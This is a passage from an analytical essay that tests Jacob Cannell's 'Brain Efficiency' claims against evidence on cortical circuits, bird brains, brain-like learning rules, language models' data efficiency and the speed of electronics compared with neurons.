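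Other researchers give more weight to the similarities. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (2021) describes these similarities as enormous support for a shared microcircuit, although complete maps of the synapses exist only for small parts of the mouse cortex. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) also defends a shared circuit, and suggests that layers differ in thickness between areas because the areas have different workloads. But it limits the theory to sensory cortex, citing evidence that the frontal cortex performs different computations.

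Cortical areas might be wired differently and still share a common procedure, just as an engineer can make an artificial network wider or deeper without changing its learning rule. But an exception for the frontal cortex would weaken Cannell's argument, because people rely heavily on that area for planning and reasoning, and premise 1 is supposed to extend the evidence from vision to those abilities.

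### What birds add

Evidence from birds suggests that the circuit is much older. In birds, reptiles and mammals, sensory signals pass through a similar chain of three kinds of neuron: one receives the signal, one combines it with others, and one sends the result out. If all three groups inherited this chain from their last common ancestor, it is about 320 million years old.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested this by studying how the chain develops in chicks, mice and geckos. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should form from the same part of the embryo by the same programme. They labelled new neurons at different times in chick embryos and compared which genes were active in the cells of each species. In the main sensory region of the chick brain, the neurons that receive the signal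 form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. That region also grows from a different part of the embryo than the mouse cortex. The excitatory neurons, which carry the signal along the chain, differ between chicks and mice, while the inhibitory neurons, which reduce activity, are much the same. A companion study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found a similar difference between the two classes.

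Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and became alike. This contradicts the claim that selection has worked on one circuit for 320 million years, but it also supports Cannell's case. If two lineages reached a similar design separately, that design is probably good and less likely to be an accident of history. But both lineages had to build it from neurons, and they inherited similar inhibitory cells. The similarity is therefore evidence about which circuit works best in neural tissue, and a different one might work better in silicon.

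Birds also raise a doubt about what the layers are for. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, report that birds have cortex-like layers and columns only in their sensory areas, and that the region that does the job of our prefrontal cortex has neither. They suggest that layers suit the senses because an image arrives as a flat map, and stacked sheets of neurons can analyse each point for several features, such as colour and edges, while keeping the map intact.

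Some birds nevertheless make tools, handle abstract numbers and plan ahead, as *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* describes, so advanced thought does not require the layered circuit. Birds may run the same algorithm on different wiring, but nobody has shown that they do. Until someone does, we can infer little from the age of the layered circuit about how well evolution has refined the machinery of reasoning.

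### When can engineers improve on an evolved design?

Stocker argues in *Credo for optimality* that perception's optimality follows directly from the theory of evolution, because animals that act optimally are more likely to survive and reproduce. He means optimal given the brain's internal limits, such as how much information its neurons can represent. An engineer building a machine without those limits might still do better.

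In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a test for proposed human enhancements that applies to any evolved design. Someone who proposes an improvement should explain why it has not already evolved. Without a good explanation, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

One good explanation is that the constraints have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (about 60% in newborns). If a mutation improved the cortex's inference but made the brain use 10% more energy, the body would need 2% more food, and selection could easily remove the mutation in a hungry population. The width of the birth canal similarly limits the size of a baby's head. An AI developer can buy more electricity and put the computer in a larger building.

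The designer may also want something that selection did not reward. For example, greater mathematical ability might not have helped our ancestors have more surviving children, and might even have left them with fewer, but a designer can still aim for that ability.

Finally, some improvements were out of evolution's reach. Living cells cannot make high-performance silicon chips. Other changes need more time than evolution has had, or would require a harmful intermediate stage. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix. People might be better off without one because it can become dangerously infected, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection cannot gradually eliminate it. The appendix is stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that any small change makes worse even though a large change would improve it.

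Most of these limits concern hardware. Food and head size restrict how large and power-hungry a brain can be, and slow nerve fibres restrict how quickly its parts can communicate. This fits Cannell's view that hardware is where machines can most obviously win. Bostrom and Sandberg also caution that before attributing a missing improvement to evolution's lack of a tool, one must check that evolution could not have achieved the same effect by other means. This helps Cannell's case, because the lack of silicon does not explain why the cortex would lack a better inference procedure if neurons could have run it.

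But some procedures are hard for neurons to run. Many artificial vision networks learn one edge detector and apply it at every position in the image. *Brain Efficiency* concedes that this is difficult or impossible for the brain, where each synapse is a physical object in one place, so the brain has to learn a separate detector for each position. The best procedure for neural tissue can therefore be worse than one that a computer can run.

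The way brains grow also limits the designs evolution can try. The genome cannot list every connection, so it specifies rough rules, and tissue grows by repeating a simple pattern. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that this pushed evolution towards a simple, general learning procedure, since short genetic recipes are much easier to find. That makes it more plausible that evolution found the best of the short recipes, but an engineer can also try designs that take a very long description.

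Local optima are the most serious problem for the argument from age, because a design can last a long time without being the best. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot that octopus eyes lack. The vertebrate arrangement has lasted roughly 500 million years, presumably because no series of small, useful changes leads out of it. The cortical circuit could be stuck in the same way, since so much of the brain depends on it.

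### How many steps does recognition take?

*Brain Efficiency* also makes an argument based on the circuit's *depth* (the number of stages that must run one after another) rather than its age. The brain recognises a complex scene in only about 10 to 100 stages, at roughly 10 milliseconds each. Cannell concludes that cortical circuits have close to the minimum depth for such tasks.

These timings show how many stages the brain uses, but not how few would be enough. Two stages are always enough if the circuit can be as wide as necessary. Suppose 64 inputs are each on or off, and the task is to tell whether an odd number are on. A narrow circuit can combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 6 stages and 63 units. A two-stage circuit could instead have one detector for every pattern with an odd number of inputs on, followed by a single unit that responds if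 any detector does. It would need about 9 × 10^18 detectors, roughly 100 million times the number of neurons in a human brain. The minimum depth therefore depends on the number of neurons available, and nobody has calculated it for recognising a scene.

Even so, the small number of stages supports the hardware route in one respect. If the brain recognises something in 10 stages, a better algorithm on equally slow components could be at most 10 times as fast, because it would need at least one stage. Any larger speedup would require faster components.

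This limit is much looser for slow thought. Someone who works on a proof for ten minutes has time for 60,000 sequential stages, and a better method might need only a few hundred. Cannell still concludes that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock speed. That may be true of recognising a face, but evidence from quick recognition does not show that it is true of working on a proof.

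### Why artificial networks learn the same features

Many neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Artificial networks trained on natural images learn similar edge detectors in their first layers when each unit is connected only to a small patch of the image. *Brain Efficiency* notes that these detectors appear so reliably that their absence often means someone has made a mistake.

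A theory called *sparse coding* explains why. It describes a patch of an image, x, as a sum of features φᵢ, each used in some amount aᵢ. The best features and amounts make this total as small as possible:

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first part is the error in the description. The second part penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. In photographs, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness except where one object ends and another begins. A single edge can therefore describe many points, and edge detectors keep the sum of the two parts low. V1 appears to solve this problem very well, which is some of the best evidence for premise 2 outside the experiments on combining cues.

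The resemblance is weaker evidence about how V1 learns. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reports that many different learning algorithms produce cortex-like features from suitable data, and calls this a computational proof that one learning algorithm is enough. But if many algorithms arrive at the same features, finding those features in V1 is mainly evidence about the structure of photographs. It doesn't show which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether that algorithm is the best of them.

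Cannell also sees convergence in the visual system's larger features. Networks with brain-like constraints develop some of these, such as two separate processing streams and regions that specialise in particular categories. He argues that because evolution and engineering have reached similar solutions, those solutions are probably efficient. But he also describes deep learning as a form of reverse-engineering the brain. The more engineers copied the brain rather than arriving at the design independently, the weaker this evidence is.

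### From vision to reasoning

*Brain Efficiency* applies the evidence from vision to thought in general. Cannell argues that because the cortex is a general learning system, showing that it is efficient at one well-understood task is enough to show that it is efficient overall. This argument depends entirely on premise 1, for which the evidence is weakest in the frontal cortex.

Even if the whole cortex runs one procedure, it could suit some subjects better than others. Suppose someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The pictures would contain the same information, but they would be much harder to learn from for a network that connects each unit only to neighbouring pixels, because related pixels would no longer be close together. Selection has had hundreds of millions of years to fit animal brains to the regularities of sights and sounds, but almost no time to fit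 them to those of algebra or quantum mechanics, which may be quite different.

Cannell can reply that people do learn quantum mechanics, and that they use the cortex to do it. That is good evidence that the cortex is general, but a general learner can still be slow or wasteful. A footnote to *Brain Efficiency* also limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. He writes that the case that brain circuits are inefficient is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and theoretical physics is newer than that.

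## Does the brain learn better than machines do?

A child masters the grammar of a language after hearing about 50 million words, while developers train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on trillions. The brain is therefore much more data-efficient. The gap means that AI algorithms have a lot of room to improve, but it doesn't show that the brain is near the limit of data efficiency. Part of the gap probably comes from the brain's size and its other senses rather than from a better way of learning.

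### How a network learns

Learning changes a system's knowledge, while inference only applies it. An artificial network learns by changing its *weights*, the numbers that multiply the signals passing through its connections. They are the counterpart of synapse strengths in the brain. The hard part is deciding which weights to change after a mistake, since a large model has billions of them and most affected the answer. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*.

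AI developers solve it with *backpropagation*. Suppose a network has just two connections in a row, with weights of 0.5 and 2. An input of 1 gives the middle unit an activity of 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The right answer is 2, so the output is 1 too low.

The computer now works backwards to find how strongly each weight affects the output. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by half as much, because the signal it multiplies is 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice as much, because the second weight doubles the change. The computer multiplies each of these effects, 0.5 and 2, by the error and by a small step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the weight. The first weight rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and the second by 0.05 to 2.05, so the output becomes 1.435, which is closer to 2.

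In a network with many layers, the computer passes the error back one layer at a time. A single backward pass gives the *gradient*, which is the direction and relative size of the change for every weight. This pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Without this method, the computer would have to nudge each weight separately and rerun the whole network each time.

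### Why the brain probably does something else

The computer could correct the first weight only because it had access to the second. A synapse can't do this, because it passes signals in one direction and cannot detect the strength of the next synapse. The brain has many fibres running backwards, but these belong to other neurons with their own synapses, whose strengths would have to match those of the forward connections for exact backpropagation.

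Timing is another obstacle. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* points out that backpropagation needs separate phases for using the network and for correcting it, and must store every unit's activity between them. Also, the error signal in an artificial network doesn't change the units' activity, whereas feedback in the brain strongly affects how neurons fire.

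Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues used this last fact in *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020). They proposed that feedback pushes neurons towards the activity that would have given a better answer. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without this push serves as an approximate error signal, which a synapse can respond to using only local information. They also argued that natural selection would favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" that efficient learning needs (quoted in Yuan, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*, 2020).

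If they are right, the brain approximates the gradient, which a computer can calculate exactly. That would count against premise 2, the claim that the cortical algorithm is the best possible or near it. But a better estimate of the gradient is an advantage only if following the gradient is the best way to learn, and some neuroscientists doubt that it is.

### Settling first, then learning

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain uses a learning rule that suits animals better than backpropagation. Under backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. Under their rule, *prospective configuration*, the neurons first settle into a pattern of activity that fits the correct answer, and the synapses then change to make that pattern easier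 to produce.

The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should then expect the sound less and the smell as much as before. In a simple numerical version, sight activates one middle neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three connections have a weight of 1. Both predictions are then 1, but the sound turns out to be 0.

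With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation lowers both the weight from sight to the middle neuron and the weight from the middle neuron to the sound to 0.8, because both contributed to the error. The next time the bear sees the river, its expectation of the sound is 0.64, but its expectation of the smell has also dropped, to 0.8, although the smell was there.

With prospective configuration, the middle neuron first settles at the activity that best fits everything the bear has observed. In a standard version of the model, this means making the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible:

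(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

where h is the neuron's activity. The three terms are its mismatch with the signal from sight, with the missing sound and with the smell. The sum is smallest at h = 2/3. At that activity the neuron predicts too little smell, so the weight to the smell rises slightly while the other two fall. The new expectations are about 0.85 for the sound and 0.97 for the smell. The sound is unlearned more slowly here, but for a given reduction in the sound, the damage to the smell is less than a third of what backpropagation causes.

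Song and colleagues found the same advantage in simulated networks. Prospective configuration reduced errors faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network that classified images, and it did better when the network had few examples, had to learn several tasks in turn or update after every example. They tuned the step size separately for each rule, so a poor setting for backpropagation doesn't explain the result. They also report that prospective configuration reproduces patterns of behaviour from experiments on people and rats that backpropagation does not.

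This is reasonable evidence that better rules than plain backpropagation exist for an animal, which has to act on each experience as it comes. AI developers don't have that constraint, and they average the corrections from many examples before changing the weights, which removes much of the interference. The simulations also used variants of classic test problems, not anything like a modern language model.

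### Hinton's case for backpropagation

Hinton later came to suspect that machines have the better learning rule. In interviews in 2023, he said that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while a large language model has at most a trillion or so. Yet a model such as GPT-4 stores far more facts than any one person knows. He suggested that backpropagation may therefore be better than the brain's method at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections.

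The comparison is rough, since much of the brain deals with seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a test of facts doesn't measure. One explanation for such a large difference is that brains have many connections and little data to learn from, while machines have had the reverse. *Brain Efficiency* gives a person about 2 × 10^14 synapses and 10^10 moments of experience in a lifetime, or 20,000 synapses per moment. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. By the same essay's figures, its training text came to about 400 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads, so it had less than half a weight per token.

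The brain has plenty of connections but little experience, so it benefits from a rule that learns a lot from each event, even if that takes many synapses. A language model has few weights for the amount of text it learns from, so it benefits from a rule that fits a great deal of text into them. Hinton and Song and colleagues could both be right, because each rule may be better at saving the resource its learner is short of.

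### Words, pictures and games

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At that rate, a person would hear some 800 million words by the age of 80, not counting reading. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or around 27 trillion words at three words per four tokens. That is about 30,000 times the 80-year-old's total and more than 500,000 times the five-year-old's. The models also learn over a hundred languages and more facts than any one person knows, so these ratios overstate how much text a model would need just to match one person.

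Cannell made a smaller comparison in 2022 in *Brain Efficiency*, which estimates that an older person has taken in 10 billion words and that GPT-3 was trained on about 100 billion. The human figure is too high, because it assumes five words per second for 64 years without a break for sleep or silence. Even so, Cannell estimated that a model of GPT-3's type would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance, and he accepted that the brain was well ahead on language.

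He judged brains and machines to be about even in vision. By 2021, networks trained on about 100 labelled photographs per category could match a trained person at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. A person would need about 40 hours to look at all 100,000 photographs once, at a second or two each, and the networks went through them several times.

His comparison for the board game Go contains an arithmetic error. He estimated that a professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, trained on about 400,000. He then estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, trained on 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, the same as the professional. But he based this on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, or 4 million games at the same number of positions per game. On his own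 assumptions, AlphaZero used about 100 times as many games as a professional. He also noted that these programs examine at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a person does, so they learn less from each one.

### What models learn from a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers have tried to close the language gap in an annual competition, the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on the first round, ordinary language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child and still do worse than people on many tests.

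A common test of grammar gives the model pairs of sentences, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and checks which one it assigns the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model in their survey scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. Learning basic grammar evidently does not require trillions of words. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion from the first round of the challenge, but added that the models do not yet achieve this by means plausible for a human mind.

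The small models do much worse beyond the basics. On constructions that children rarely hear, one model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words were barely better than chance at forming questions. On general language understanding, the 2025 entries still scored below both people and Llama. Charpentier and colleagues found that the small models could not reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than a child needs before learning a new game from a few examples.

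The 2026 results show no breakthrough. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that an autonomous AI research system designed and trained. On 8 September, it led the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word category with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, while the best entry from another team averaged 41.80. The leading entries scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%.

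These models also reread their text. Ten passes over 100 million words add up to a billion words, twenty times what the five-year-old has heard. The organisers of the early rounds defended this by saying that people can go back to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating memory as equivalent to a verbatim second reading. More passes improved the 2024 entries, so the organisers have since limited models to about ten passes.

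### Buying data efficiency with computation

Until recently, AI developers had little reason to use text efficiently, because the web supplied plenty. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that training computation grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by only 3%. They asked how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation.

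Rereading the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit then shrinks quickly, according to research that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes, or too large a network, the model begins to memorise its text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They countered this with much stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero during training so that the model keeps only widely useful patterns. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned this way, larger networks kept learning more from the same text.

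They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which improved results further because each network picks up somewhat different patterns. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. In a test on mathematical text, several networks trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard method trained on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain. A single small network trained to imitate the group kept much of the benefit.

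A group called Q Labs went further within months. In its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a set of networks with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion.

These gains will not all multiply together, because many of the methods fix the same problem. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated reports that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, learn more from limited text than ordinary ones. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds with strong weight decay. Hiding some words from an ordinary model helped further, but only as much as having 1.3 times the text.

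A tenfold gain is large by engineering standards but small compared with a gap of 10,000 times or more. The researchers achieved it by spending more computation on larger networks, which is as much a hardware solution as an algorithmic one. The Q Labs networks had 180 weights per token, compared with less than half a weight per token for GPT-3 and 20,000 synapses per moment for the brain. If a machine learns more from each example as this ratio rises, part of the brain's data efficiency may come from having so many synapses, and a large enough network with an ordinary learning rule might gain much of the same benefit. Nobody has tested this at a ratio anywhere near the brain's.

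### Is the comparison fair?

Evolution may have given children a head start in learning grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child moves the main verb and says "is the boy who is smiling happy?", although a simpler rule would be to move the first "is". Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized amounts of text tend to prefer rules based on surface order. The genome is far too small to hold the contents of trillions of words, but it could hold a preference for certain kinds of rule. If that preference is specific to language, it explains some of children's fast learning that would otherwise be credited to a general cortical algorithm, which weakens the support for premise 2. Bazin and colleagues stress that their evidence does not settle whether children need such a preference.

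Children also see, touch and hear what the words refer to. *Brain Efficiency* puts a lifetime of human experience at about 10^15 bits and GPT-3's training text at 10^12, so on this measure the person has received 1,000 times more data. But researchers have found it hard to improve language learning by adding other senses. The 2025 BabyLM round attracted only one model trained on pictures as well as text, and it did worse than the organisers' own models, perhaps because the picture data was in a form that was hard to use. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight, at least, is not essential.

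A child chooses what to look at and asks about what puzzles them, while a language model mostly reads what its developers collected. Cannell suggested that a model could learn from less text if a smaller model first picked out the most informative parts. BabyLM entrants have tried related ideas. Putting the simplest text first has not helped consistently, but choosing what the model practises next based on its progress has had substantial effects.

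Inherited preferences, richer input, choice of material and size probably all reduce how much of the gap we should attribute to the learning rule. None of the experiments so far shows by how much.

### What the gap implies for premise 2

AI algorithms could improve a great deal before they learned language from as little data as a child does. This is evidence against a strong version of premise 4, on which algorithms soon run out of room to improve. However, some of the improvement may come from using more computation rather than better methods.

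The gap is much weaker evidence of how close the brain is to the theoretical best. A learner that needs 10,000 times fewer words than its rivals could still need 100 times more than an ideal learner would. However, Cannell argues on theoretical grounds that the brain and deep learning are both already in the best complexity class. He imagines an ideal learner that holds many candidate models in memory and discards about half of them with each bit of evidence, and derives that its errors should fall as a power of the computation used in training. Deep learning follows such a pattern, and he infers that the brain does too.

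Even if the brain does follow such a curve, the exponent matters a great deal. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much computation if error falls with the tenth root of computation, but only 32 times as much if it falls with the fifth root. Two learners can therefore follow the same kind of law while one needs far less computation, and the argument does not establish which exponent is the best possible.

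A machine that reached human skill from less experience than a person needs would count directly against premise 2, most clearly if it also used no more computation than a brain. The nearest candidates come from games. *Brain Efficiency* mentions EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from only about two hours of play, without a person's childhood experience of handling objects. But it also trained on a huge number of simulated moves, so it may have replaced experience with computation, as the Q Labs networks did with text. Atari games are also far simpler than a language.

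## How much faster is electronics than neural tissue?

A transistor can switch about a million times as often as the fastest neuron can fire, so premise 3, that electronics is far faster than neural tissue, is true of single components. Working systems lose much of that advantage. In late 2026, large language models typically write about 15 to 400 times as fast as a person can type, and the largest simulations of brain tissue run more slowly than the tissue itself.

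### Components and wires

A neuron needs about a millisecond to fire and recover, which limits it to roughly 1,000 spikes per second. Most neurons fire only 1 to 100 times per second. A computer chip times its operations with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a fixed rate. The clock in Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI models, ticks 1.755 billion times per second.

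A chip running at a billion clock cycles per second is a million times as fast as a neuron firing at its maximum rate of about 1,000 times per second, 10 million times as fast as one firing 100 times per second, and a billion times as fast as one firing once per second. A million is the fairest figure for component speed because it is based on how fast neurons can fire rather than how often they actually do.

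Wires have a similar advantage over nerve fibres. The fastest fibres carry spikes at about 100 metres per second, while signals in a wire travel at more than half the speed of light, which is about 150 million metres per second. A spike needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross the 15 cm length of a brain, and an electrical signal covers the same distance in about a nanosecond.

But an AI system may fill racks of computers across a large room. A signal takes about 0.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel 100 metres, so a system that size can communicate from end to end only about 2,000 times as fast as a brain. A chip would wait several hundred ticks of its clock for that signal to arrive.

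### A year in thirty seconds

In another LessWrong post, from 2011, Cannell calculated that a mind running a million times as fast as a person's would experience a year roughly every 30 seconds, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds.

Cannell had in mind a machine that would copy the cortical circuit in silicon, using *memristors* as synapses. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a connection's strength and apply it in the same place. He estimated that a brain-sized machine would need about 10^14 memristors, which would cost around $200,000 if they became as cheap as he expected flash memory to be.

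He thought communication would be harder. He estimated that the brain's regions exchange about 100 gigabits (10^11 bits) per second. A copy running a million times as fast would have to exchange 10^17 bits per second, and he hoped that optical links between and within chips would eventually carry that much. Hewlett-Packard had planned to sell the memristors by 2013 but never brought them to market.

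Cannell's million-fold speedup was a forecast for a kind of machine that nobody has yet built, and he expected far less from ordinary chips. A GPU stores most of its data in separate memory and has to fetch them before it can calculate. He estimated that a high-end GPU of the time could fetch only about 100 bytes out of every billion in one tick, whereas the cortex can use nearly all its synapses at every step because each one stores and applies its own strength. He therefore thought that GPUs simulating a cortex might run at about normal human speed.

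GPUs have improved enormously since then, but their memory capacity has grown about as fast as their memory bandwidth. Cannell's figures imply that a GPU in 2011, running at a billion ticks per second, could read its whole memory about 100 times per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read its whole memory about 40 times per second.

### Allowing a thousand steps per spike

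In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious estimate. They start with transistors that switch billions of times per second and neurons that spike, at the fast end, 100 times per second. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike:

10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

They conclude that a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person thinks, even on modern hardware.

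Critics objected that a spike involves far more than 1,000 transistor operations. That is true if one counts every transistor, since a neuron has thousands of synapses and a chip may use tens of thousands of transistors for a single multiplication. But the estimate depends on how many steps must follow one another, because operations that run in parallel take no extra time if the chip has enough circuits.

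On a simple model of a neuron, a circuit needs fewer than 1,000 clock ticks to do the neuron's calculation. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by the strength of a synapse and adds up the results. If each synapse has its own circuit, all the multiplications can happen at once, in about eight ticks. Adding 1,024 results in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. At four ticks per round, the whole calculation takes about 48 ticks. Real neurons may do more than this, but the allowance of 1,000 ticks is about 20 times what the simple model needs.

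The weak part of the estimate is the phrase "modern hardware". The estimate is reasonable for modern transistors in a circuit designed for the purpose, but it doesn't describe the GPUs that run today's models, which have far fewer than one circuit per synapse.

### Why a billion ticks yield 50 tokens

Nvidia's A100, an older GPU, has a clock that can tick 1.41 billion times per second. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil argues that one of those ticks is much too short for any useful piece of work.

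The chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them. Reading from the nearest and smallest store of data on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. The chip also needs time to set up each new task. Because of these delays, an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to multiply even two small matrices (tables of numbers).

Erdil found that a matrix multiplication that makes good use of a GPU takes even longer, at least about 100 microseconds. The matrices must be large to keep all of the GPU's many arithmetic circuits busy.

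A language model must do many of these multiplications in sequence, because each layer of the network works on the output of the layer before. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two successive multiplications in each:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

The model can therefore write about 50 tokens per second in any one answer. The clock ticks 28 million times for each token.

Erdil's calculation favors the GPU by assuming that it performs a step called attention alongside the other steps in each layer. Attention lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text. In the original design of these networks, attention comes before the other steps, which would roughly double the number of steps in sequence.

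This limits serial speed but not throughput, because the same chips can process tokens for many other users during those 20 milliseconds.

The figure of 50 tokens per second mainly reflects what is economical, not a physical limit of GPUs. If each multiplication took its minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the 200 needed for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. But most of the chip's arithmetic circuits would then be idle, and every token would cost far more.

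Erdil concluded more broadly that AI models in 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He put the brain's throughput at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and estimated that a leading model needed 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. By these estimates, the brain does enough computation to generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, far more than the models produced. This is a fair comparison of throughput, but it does not show that the brain completes a chain of steps any faster, since no person thinks up 1,000 tokens of text in a second.

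One reply to Erdil was that if a clock tick is too short to count as a unit of thought, so is a spike, since the brain also needs many steps in sequence to do anything useful. Cannell estimates that one stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds. Erdil calculates that a GPU takes 200 microseconds to process one layer, which is 50 times as fast. This ratio is rough, because a layer and a stage may not do equal amounts of work, but it is a much better estimate than a million of the difference in serial thinking speed.

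### How to recover the lost speed

An engineer who works on AI chips accepted Erdil's account of GPUs but proposed different hardware, in which every connection in the network has its own circuit for multiplying and adding. The engineer calculated that an H100 has about 564,000 such circuits, which it reuses for one part of the network after another. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 175 billion, about 310,000 times as many, but none would have to wait for its weight to arrive from memory.

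The engineer claimed that this could run a network one to two million times as fast as the brain, but a worked example in the same discussion supports a smaller figure. In the example, a signal passes through 187 layers. The brain takes one millisecond per layer, or 187 milliseconds in total, and the chip takes ten clock ticks per layer, or 1,870 in total. To be a million times as fast as the brain, the chip would have to complete those ticks in 187 nanoseconds, which requires 10 billion ticks per second. At the H100's actual clock speed, it would be about 175,000 times as fast.

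Erdil answered that the machine would be so large that signal travel time would slow it down. For a network with 10^15 connections, he estimated a chip of about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so such a chip could synchronise all its parts at most about 300,000 times per second. The engineer replied that thousands of smaller chips could each run on their own clock and exchange results through optical fibres, and that nobody would build the machine as one chip with one clock. Erdil pointed out that the fibres would still delay each token.

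Erdil called the idea quite speculative, and even the engineer didn't think such a machine made commercial sense yet. When a network generates a single answer, only one layer is active at a time, so a machine with separate circuits for 100 layers would leave 99% of them idle. The engineer expected companies to get more value from slower chips that reuse their circuits and serve many customers. If so, much of the possible speedup will go unused until someone is willing to pay for it.

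A less extreme solution is to keep the weights on the same chip as the arithmetic. In an account of how it runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company Cerebras (2026) explains that a GPU spends much of its time moving weights in from separate memory chips. Adding GPUs does not always help, because they have to exchange results after every layer, and beyond a certain number this takes more time than the extra chips save.

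Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. Cerebras uses a whole wafer as one chip, with 900,000 small processors and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them. Together, the processors can read 21 petabytes (21 × 10^15 bytes) per second, enough to read the entire memory about 480,000 times per second, while an H100 can read all of its own memory about 40 times per second. A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers and sends only the results from one to the next.

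*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by Gwern Branwen, lists ten ways to cut delays further. Several concern hardware. Engineers could run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, build chips for one type of network, wire a particular model's weights permanently into the silicon, or compute with light. They could also train a model as a single circuit of logic gates with no layers, so that signals pass through fewer gates in sequence.

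The rest of Gwern's list consists of better methods. Developers could train models to reason in fewer words, merge or remove layers, and let a model stop computing early when a token is easy to predict. A model could try several short lines of reasoning at once and keep the best, or prepare replies to what the user is likely to say next. It could also write programs in a language designed to need very few tokens. Some of the gains in serial speed that people credit to fast hardware therefore come from better algorithms.

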